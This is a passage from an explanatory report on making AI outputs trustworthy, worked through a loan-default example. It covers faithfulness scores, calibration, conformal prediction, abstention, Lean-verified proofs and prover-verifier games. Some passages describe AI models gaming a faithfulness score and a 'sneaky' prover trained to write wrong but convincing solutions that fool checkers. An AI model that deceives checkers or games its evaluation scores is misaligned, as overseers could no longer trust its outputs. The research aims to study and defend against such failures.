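Peter Hase and Christopher Potts proposed a method in 2026 that comes closer to identifying what causes a prediction. It rewards explanations that help a reader predict how the model will behave on changed inputs. Suppose an explanation attributes an estimate of 31% to the applicant's debts, and a reader infers that changing her postcode would leave the estimate the same. The developer changes the postcode and runs the model again. If the estimate falls to 22%, the reader's prediction was wrong and the explanation earns no reward.

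This method uses the logic of the hint test as a training objective instead of a measurement. The developer has to compare the reader's predictions with those the reader would make from the application alone. If the reader is right 85% of the time without the explanation and 88% with it, the explanation has added only three percentage points. Training also corrects only the failures that somebody tests. If nobody changes the postcode, training doesn't penalize an explanation that omits it.

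### Making a model consistent with itself

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that many failures have a common source, which is that developers usually score one response at a time. Each response may look sensible even though several of them together don't make sense. They propose scoring groups of related responses and maximising

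L(θ) + λ E[φ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the ordinary training objective, and λ is the weight given to consistency. In their simplest version, φ is 0 for a consistent group of responses and −1 for an inconsistent one, and E[φ] is its average. For the loan model, two copies of a file that differ only in an underwriter's opinion should receive the same estimate. Training for this consistency would reduce the opinion's influence on the estimate, so there would be less to disclose in an explanation.

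Developers can use the same approach to compare a model's description of its behaviour with what it does. If the model predicts that it would approve the applicant with a debt ratio of 38%, the developer can run it on the same application with that ratio. When the description and the behaviour disagree, training can change either one to match the other. Only correcting the description makes the model better at explaining the decisions it already makes. Changing the behaviour can make a false explanation true, which may be desirable if the explanation was that the model ignores postcodes. But the lender would then have a different model and would need to check its accuracy again.

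Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a model that refused everyone for the same reason would be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary objective L in the formula. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The case for the general method still rests mainly on the argument that it unites many existing techniques, and a lender would need evidence about the particular technique its supplier used.

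### Why training on a faithfulness score can spoil it

Once a developer trains a model to raise a score, a high score is weaker evidence of what the score was meant to measure. In the hint test with 1,000 loan files, for example, the underwriter's opinion decided the outcome in about 120. Training on the mention rate could teach the model to cite the underwriter in every explanation. The model would then score 100%, even though the opinion hadn't decided the outcome in the other 880 or so files. Counting the mentions in those files would expose this.

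A flawed score can do more damage when used for training than when used only for measurement. The step-deletion score that Angdembay and colleagues examined tended to rate unfaithful traces above faithful ones, so training a model to raise it could reward unfaithful traces. Methods that rely on a reader model have a similar weakness, because training may tailor explanations to that model and make them less useful to people.

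Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of both training and the choice between versions, preferably tests that work differently from the ones they use. If a company trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best hint-test score, it has optimised for that score even though no version was trained on it. A lender comparing suppliers should ask which tests each developer used for training or selection, and rely more on the others.

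## Stating confidence, limits and known failure modes

A refusal letter might correctly tell the loan applicant that her debts raised her estimated risk of default to 31%. But if people with that estimate default much less often, the lender has refused her because of an inaccurate estimate. Reasons alone don't reveal this error, so the lender has to compare the model's estimates with how often borrowers actually defaulted.

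### Checking the 31% estimate against past loans

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so about 31% of the borrowers it gives a 31% chance of defaulting should default. Calibration is a property of a whole population of predictions (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*), so it can't show whether any single estimate was right.

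The lender has records of loans it made before it used the model. Suppose it runs the model on those old applications and finds 200 borrowers with estimated default risks near 31%. Of these, 44 (22%) defaulted. The score overstates the risk by about nine percentage points, and the corrected figure is below the lender's 25% limit.

With only 200 borrowers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 28%, so the lender can be fairly sure that 31% is too high but less sure that the true rate is under its 25% limit. Loan officers approved all 200, so these borrowers may be safer than today's applicants with the same score. If the lender chose the limit by looking at the scores of loans that lost money, it would have to recalculate the limit along with the scores.

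The Brier score measures the error of probability estimates:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the estimate for borrower *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. For the 200 borrowers, an estimate of 31% gives a score of about 0.180, while 22%, the actual default rate, gives 0.172. The difference of 0.008 is the square of the nine-point error. The score is still 0.172 with the correct rate because the estimate doesn't identify which 44 people will default.

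Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions with similar scores and averages the gaps between the predicted and actual rates. Suppose the lender also has 800 borrowers with estimates near 6%, of whom 40, or 5%, defaulted. The average gap is

0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 percentage points

which sounds small, although the error is large close to the refusal limit. A useless model can also do well on this measure. If it gave all 1,000 borrowers an estimate of 8.4%, their overall default rate, its calibration error would be zero, but the lender couldn't use it to tell a safe borrower from a risky one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a similar example. The Brier score ranks the two models correctly, at 0.077 for the useless one and 0.074 for the lender's. A supplier that reports calibration should therefore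 give both measures, and the results for each band of scores.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for turning past errors into a range that contains the right answer a chosen share of the time. Suppose the lender has a second model that predicts applicants' monthly income a year from now, and it predicts 3,000 for our applicant. To get a range with 90% coverage, the lender can:

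1. Take 99 past borrowers whose records the developers didn't use to train the model, and calculate how far each prediction missed.
2. Sort the 99 misses and find the 90th smallest, which might be 450.
3. Give the new applicant a range of 3,000 plus or minus 450.

This works because the applicant's own miss, still unknown, would be the hundredth. If she is no different in kind from the other 99, her miss is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of theirs. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted failure rate α, the lender uses the miss ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A poor model still achieves 90% coverage, but with a wider range. This range is useful to a loan officer because debt payments of 1,260 would take 49% of an income of 2,550 but only 37% of an income of 3,450.

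The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the past ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A recession breaks this assumption. If layoffs push 25 of the next 100 incomes outside their ranges, actual coverage is 75%, and the lender will learn this only by counting the misses. Asking the model how sure it is may not help. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) notes that a conformal procedure can add calibration to a language model from outside, but cites evidence that models' self-assessments get worse when conditions change.

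Even in stable conditions, the 90% is an average over all applicants. If a fifth of them are self-employed, coverage could be 95% for employees and only 70% for the self-employed.

For default itself, the method gives a list containing repayment, default or both. Near the limit, the list will often contain both, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help the lender decide. The lender needs another method to get a range for the probability, such as the 22% to 40% in the applicant's original caveat. For instance, the lender could retrain the model on different samples of past loans and see how much the estimate changes.

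### How well language models state their confidence

A language model can state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish this stated confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens and from behaviour such as hedging. Users normally see only the text, not the token probabilities. One of these signals may be well calibrated when another isn't, so a requirement should specify which one the supplier has to test.

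ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored the confidence they stated. Some questions had answers that the models couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always claimed 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models in the test.

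*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 older models, found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in research on people. When they had to predict someone's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on these questions than ordinary chat models, with average calibration errors of 0.037 and 0.150 respectively. Small models can be far worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

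Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the exact figures are out of date. The results are still a good reason to check "high confidence" in a loan file before accepting it, especially in difficult cases.

Stated confidence, like stated reasons, can be unfaithful. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal numbers, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the internal numbers to align the two reduced the calibration error. A lender that rents its model usually can't do this, but it can compare stated confidence with results and correct it, as it did when it corrected 31% to 22%.

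### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A system can abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence is too low. Language models often fail to do this even when asked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper attributes this partly to the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. A model that is only 10% sure of an answer therefore gains an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests reward guessing.

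Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to lose one point by answering, so it should abstain.

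Models don't necessarily follow such a rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. With a target of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, they barely took the target into account.

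Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 test by Kalai's group, four leading models abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than if they had always abstained.

Alternatively, the lender can get a probability from the model, correct it against past results, and have ordinary software send uncertain files to a loan officer. A stricter threshold then can't produce more automatic decisions. Moon found that this method beat the models' own choices at a target of 50%. But when Moon based the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the "I abstain" instruction at a target of 75%. The lender would therefore have to base the correction on its own loans. Developers can also train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language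 Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) argues mathematically that some systems need to be able to say "I don't know". It calls an AI trustworthy if it never answers incorrectly, and consistent if it correctly answers equivalent versions of the same question.

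In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments in the shortest time. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should get only the faster one, for two seconds. But the same rates can be described in many ways, including by a computer program that produces their digits one at a time.

Some AI can answer every problem correctly if each problem always arrives in a single fixed form, but any AI that has to answer every equivalent form will get infinitely many wrong, even with unlimited time and memory. Roughly, this is because the AI has to stop reading the digits of two rates at some point, and somebody who knows its code can write a question in which the rates first differ just after that point.

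The paper also proves that no checking program, even a randomized one, can reliably detect these errors on all inputs. For at least one problem, an AI can give the right answer but no AI can give a logically correct explanation of it. An AI can avoid these failures by working for a set time and then either giving a correct answer with a correct explanation or saying "I don't know". Given enough time, it can solve every problem in the collection except the one with several right answers, where the two rates are equal.

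These questions are highly artificial, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a lender's model will be wrong. It also doesn't conflict with calibration, because the paper's conclusion that an AI can't be "almost sure" is about guarantees for every possible input. A forecaster can still be right on 90% of ordinary days. The result is a reason for requirements to let systems abstain, since no system can give a correct answer and a valid explanation every time.

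### Errors that depend on the group or the input

The system's failure modes are harder to see than the caveats about a single answer, because an average can hide them. Suppose the lender divides its 200 past borrowers with scores near 31% into two groups.

| Group | Borrowers | Defaulted | Actual rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed with seasonal income | 60 | 6 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
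| Everyone else | 140 | 38 | 27% | 20% to 35% |
| All | 200 | 44 | 22% | 17% to 28% |

The score is badly wrong for the first group, whose whole range is below the 25% limit. For everyone else, these results don't show that 31% is wrong, and the best estimate is still above the limit. Correcting every score to 22% would therefore be a mistake for both groups. The lender should publish the error for each group it has enough data to measure, along with the number of cases. It can't do this for every combination of age, job and region, because most of those groups would be too small to measure.

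Other failures come from inputs outside the range the developers tested. If no past loan exceeded 20,000, the lender has no evidence about how the model handles an application for 60,000, even if the model returns an estimate as usual. Because a model's confidence may be unreliable when conditions change, a separate program should check each application against the tested range before the model runs. Simple limits on each input will miss odd combinations, such as a very high income with a two-month credit history, so the program should also flag applications unlike any past case.

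### Right on one try and wrong on the next

A language model can give different answers to the same question, or to two versions of it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading providers for this inconsistency. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related versions. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

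On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right on every try and every version in a problem family, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). These models could solve every family given several tries, so the failures were mostly lapses on problems they were able to solve. Accuracy fell much more in weaker models. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

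The researchers built each family from a question that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these aren't typical error rates. The comparison between one try and many is more useful, because a benchmark that reports only results from one try would make the best models look almost perfect.

The lender can run a similar test by submitting each file ten times, reordering the facts each time, and counting the files whose decision changes. If our applicant's estimate varies between 23% and 34%, she was refused partly by luck. Averaging the ten estimates would make the decision more stable, but it wouldn't correct a model that overestimates her risk every time.

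### Published errors in hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasters already publish most of this information. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead, and after the season it compares the forecasts with what happened. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that official forecasts of Atlantic storms' positions in 2025 were off by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours, 53.4 at 48 hours and 162 at 120 hours. Someone deciding whether to evacuate for a storm five days away can see that its forecast position may well be off by 300 kilometres.

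The center also publishes its skill, which allows for the difficulty of the season:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses only past storms and the current storm's movement. At 48 hours the official forecasts had a skill of 72%, which implies a baseline error of about 190 nautical miles. A lender could likewise report its model's errors relative to those of a simple rule, such as one that uses only the debt ratio.

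The report also covers failure modes and checks calibration. Forecasts of storm strength were much worse than usual in 2025, partly because an unusually large share involved rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day. When forecasters gave a 10% to 30% chance that a storm would form in the Atlantic within a week, storms formed more often than that.

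AI models are now part of this system. Google DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours in 2025. By early September 2026 it was ahead of the official forecasts and every other publicly available model for the season, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). But good results on one task don't always carry over to another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but had no skill in predicting storm strength.

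An accurate track still leaves out a lot. In the presentation *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, Cangialosi shows DeepMind's forecast for Hurricane Melissa and asks whether it gives enough information to make decisions. NOAA, the agency that runs the center, explains in its account of the storm that the track was hard to predict because the models disagreed widely, the winds steering the storm were weak, and nobody knew how quickly it would develop. An emergency manager who reads this alongside the AI track learns that the track could easily change, and what to watch for.

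These reasons are about the storm and the disagreement between models. They don't explain how DeepMind's network arrived at its track, so they can't be faithful or unfaithful to the network. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that forecasters constantly need to understand why a model produced its result, and that researchers are still working on this. In the meantime, the center relies on comparing models that tend to make different kinds of error.

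A lender can't copy all of this. The center sees what every storm does within days, but a loan may take years to go bad, and the lender's published errors will cover only the people it lends to.

### Model cards and system cards

In 2019 the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. The card describes the model's intended uses, its performance for different groups and under different conditions, and any caveats. The table of default rates by group would belong in a model card.

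The leading AI companies now publish much longer documents, often called system cards, which cover a model and the safeguards around it. These documents contain dozens of test results but can omit basic information about reliability.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports and cards for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reported calibration. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4 and showed how training on human feedback affected it, so the omission isn't due to a lack of methods. Most benchmarks already score each answer as right or wrong, so to measure calibration developers would only need to record the model's confidence too.

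Even a complete card for a general-purpose model wouldn't show how the model performs on loans, so a lender that builds a credit system on one needs to write its own card from its own tests. EU law will require much of this information for credit models from December 2027.

### Rewriting "may make mistakes"

The most common caveat on AI products is one of the least useful. Michael and colleagues quote ChatGPT's version, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check, or how.

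Suppose a self-employed gardener with seasonal income applies for a loan and also gets an estimate of 31%. The loan officer might see this:

> This model may make mistakes. Please use your judgement.

The lender's own test results support something much more specific:

> This estimate is probably too high. The applicant is self-employed with seasonal income, and only 6 of 60 similar past borrowers with scores near 31% defaulted (10%). It would be better to ask for two years of accounts and decide from those than to refuse on the score.

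The software should show this warning only on files that fit the description, because officers would soon stop reading it if it appeared on all of them. An employed applicant with the same score needs a different warning. It should state that 38 of 140 similar borrowers defaulted, that this sample is too small to tell whether the true rate is above or below the 25% limit, and that a second officer should review the file. Both warnings should give the test date and model version, since retraining could remove the error or reverse it.

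## Asking for answers that can be checked without trusting the system

A lender can compare its model's estimates with thousands of past loans. Many other questions have a single answer, which the person asking may be able to check even if she could never have worked it out. Suppose a system reports that 8,051 isn't a prime number because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm the multiplication on a calculator in seconds, although finding the two factors by hand takes much longer. The check doesn't depend on how the system found the factors or whether its account of the search is faithful.

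Computer scientists call something like this pair of factors a certificate. Asking for a certificate is most useful when the oracle is more capable than its checker, because checking an answer can take far less skill than finding it.

### Three responses to oracles

Kaiser and colleagues describe three ways in which scientists have responded to systems that predict accurately but explain nothing. Some accept the predictions and use them to find facts, much as a microscope reveals things without explaining them. Others try to see how the system reaches its predictions, for example with readable models or feature attribution. The newest response is to ask the system for mathematical theories instead of predictions, without trying to see how it works inside.

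Other people can test a theory without knowing how anyone thought of it. Scientists don't submit measurements of their brain activity with a paper, as Kaiser and colleagues point out, so an AI needn't disclose its inner workings either. But the test may come long after the theory. Copernicus's theory predicted the phases of Venus, which astronomers confirmed sixty years after his death, and physicists detected gravitational waves nearly a century after Einstein predicted them.

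The same paper proposes a rough score for how intelligible a theory is:

I = 1 − (number of empirical constants / number of variables)

Empirical constants are numbers that somebody has to measure or fit to data. Einstein's E = mc² has one constant and two variables, so it scores 1/2. AlphaFold 2 also relates two variables, a protein's sequence and its shape, but it needs thousands of fitted constants and scores about −2,000. The score doesn't measure truth, since the false law F = m²a would score 1, the maximum, just as Newton's F = ma does.

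A lender could also ask for a simple theory, such as a rule that about 30% of borrowers default when their debt payments exceed 40% of their income and they have two recent late payments. The lender could test the rule as it tested the model's estimates, on past loans the system has never seen, without knowing where the rule came from.

### Outputs that people can test

Theories are one kind of checkable output. The table lists four things that a user could ask for with an answer.

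| Output | What the checker does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Runs a program that checks every step | The formal statement may not mean what she asked |
| Program with tests | Runs it on inputs with known results | The program may fail on other inputs |
| Quotation | Looks up the passage | The passage may not support the claim |
| Experiment with a stated outcome | Does the experiment and compares the result | A false theory may predict the same outcome |

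Tests are weaker evidence than they look. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on one in 1,000 inputs will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time. It takes about 3,000 tests to bring that down to 5%. The checker should also keep some tests secret, because a system with access to all of them could write a program that works only on those inputs.

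For an experiment, the system has to state its prediction in advance and say which results would count against it. Even then, a correct prediction is not proof. Kaiser and colleagues note that scientists can prove a theory false but never true, because they have to assume it will hold tomorrow as it does today.

### A proof that arrived before the understanding

A formal proof gives much more certainty. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the language is equally suitable for verifying software and hardware, so a program can come with a proof that covers every input.

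In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of conditions on *n* variables, each of which is true or false. Every condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some choice of values meets them all. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for *m* conditions as

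(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is. The paper came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

When Fortnow wrote his post two days after the announcement, he hadn't verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound, and Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data", which outside experts would help turn into understanding.

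Mathematicians knew long before AI that someone can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his adviser asked him to read an early manuscript of an important proof. Fortnow spent many hours on it and felt he had checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He really understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof.

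AI has made the gap more common. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct, partly because of a reported Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. After an earlier OpenAI result, the mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that people still had a vital role in digesting and improving the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

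Whether a certificate is enough depends on what someone wants to do. A researcher whose theorem assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis needs only the certificate to know that her theorem has lost its support. If she wants to know which other problems the new method can help solve faster, she has to understand the method. Fortnow explains, for instance, that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

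### What people must check in a formal proof

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave that check to people. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates the risk with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

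That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If someone accidentally added the condition that *a* is greater than *c*, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

Xena found a related problem in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could wrongly conclude that the code covered the conjecture itself.

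Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider did the check within a day or so, and confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

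Without such checks, the label "machine-verified" is little assurance that a result is true. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) and Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* both use it, but they reach opposite answers to the open question of whether P equals NP, so they can't both be right. Mintpath's proof relies on two added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

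The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and sets out a procedure for them:

1. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file and leaves the proof blank.
2. The system submits a file with the same statement and a proof.
3. A program called comparator confirms that the two statements match, including every definition they use, and that the proof adds no forbidden axioms.
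4. Several independently written kernels check the proof.

This catches most ways of cheating. The remaining risks include a bug shared by all the kernels and a mistake in the statement the trusted person wrote. Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false statement, so the first risk isn't purely theoretical.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they worry about haste and warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

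### Prover-verifier games

Most answers don't come as formal proofs, but developers can train a model to write ordinary reasoning that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. One language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be right. Each round had two stages:

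1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions that provers from earlier rounds had written.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earned a reward for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

The aim is a verifier that is complete, meaning it accepts the helpful prover's solutions, all of which should be right, and sound, meaning it rejects every wrong solution, including those designed to fool it. The sneaky role matters for soundness. Suppose a prover gets 80 of 100 problems right and the verifier accepts 72 of those solutions. If it also accepts 2 of the 20 wrong ones, 97% of the solutions it accepts are right. If the wrong ones are persuasive enough that it accepts 10, that falls to 88%.

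Over the rounds of training, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, which a developer has to keep under control.

Training for checkability reduced accuracy to about 60%, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. Training only for right answers gave about 80% accuracy, but people found the solutions hard to check.

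In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems, then a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. With small, older models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game. They acknowledge that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the difference. They also didn't have people judge the solutions, so they haven't shown that the rewritten ones are easier for people to check.

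Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, even if it doesn't reflect how the solver reached that answer. Translations met this standard 99.8% of the time. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is right, from explaining how the model reasoned. A checkable solution is enough for arithmetic, but the loan applicant is entitled to the reasons that actually led to her refusal, and a checkable argument that the model never used would not give her those reasons.

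The larger difficulty is that training in both experiments required problems with known answers, but an oracle is most useful when nobody knows the answer. In those cases, the method works only if what a model learns from school mathematics carries over to harder problems, which neither paper tested. Kirchner and colleagues left the problem of training with few or no known answers to future work.

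### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that an honest debater can point out the flaw in a false argument, so the judge has to assess only the disputed step. For example, if one debater claims that the loan applicant has missed two payments, the other can quote the bank record that shows otherwise.

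Studies of debate have had mixed results. According to Kirchner and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people didn't make time-limited human judges more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one adviser who is helpful half the time and misleading the other half. In 2024 Khan and colleagues trained language models only to be persuasive and found that debates between these models helped non-expert judges, both human and AI. Because the training used no information about which answers were right, this result is encouraging for questions whose answers nobody knows.

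However, most of these studies asked questions about a fictional story, and the debaters' evidence was mainly verified quotations from it. The debaters' advantage was access to the text. A judge who can read all the evidence but can't follow it is in a harder position, because a quotation won't settle the dispute. Winning a debate also doesn't produce a certificate that the answer is correct, because the judge can be wrong about both sides.

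### Answers with no certificate

The estimate of a 31% chance that our applicant will default has no certificate, because nothing the lender could inspect today would establish it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that we can believe an unexplained prediction only for reasons outside the prediction itself, such as the system's record or what we know about its training. The lender can still ask for certificates for parts of the answer, such as a bank statement that confirms the applicant's income and debt payments.

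Value judgements can't be checked this way either. Past loans can show how many good borrowers a 25% limit turns away and how much money it saves, but not whether the savings justify turning those borrowers away.

A quotation can be real and still fail to support the claim. Suppose the model recommends refusing the applicant and cites the lender's policy: "Applications with two late payments require manual review." A program that only looks up quotations would accept this one because the sentence is in the policy, even though it requires a review rather than a refusal. Someone has to read the passage, and often the text around it, to judge whether it supports the claim.

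Even a proven answer may be a poor guide to action. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could hold. The theorem is true, but a company that bought the algorithm to speed up its scheduling would gain nothing. A proof that a program calculates repayments correctly doesn't rule out that the program also sends customers' data elsewhere, unless the proven statement covers that too.

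Checking can also be risky and require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, before trying to compile it, because AI-generated code could in theory have deleted all his files. His machine then ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores.

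## Presenting reasons to the people who act on them

A system's answer often goes to a person who makes the final decision, such as a loan officer or a doctor. People who want systems to give reasons often assume that the reasons will help this person follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers test this by comparing the decisions of people who see only the answer with those of people who also see an explanation. Explanations often help less than expected, and the results depend heavily on the kind of explanation.

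### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its right advice. The two rates are

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose the lender has another model that predicts whether the income on an application matches the applicant's bank statements. Loan officers see its predictions for 100 applications and accept or overrule each one, and a full check later establishes the right answers. The lender then repeats the exercise on 100 similar applications, this time showing the officers an explanation with each prediction.

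| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 5 |

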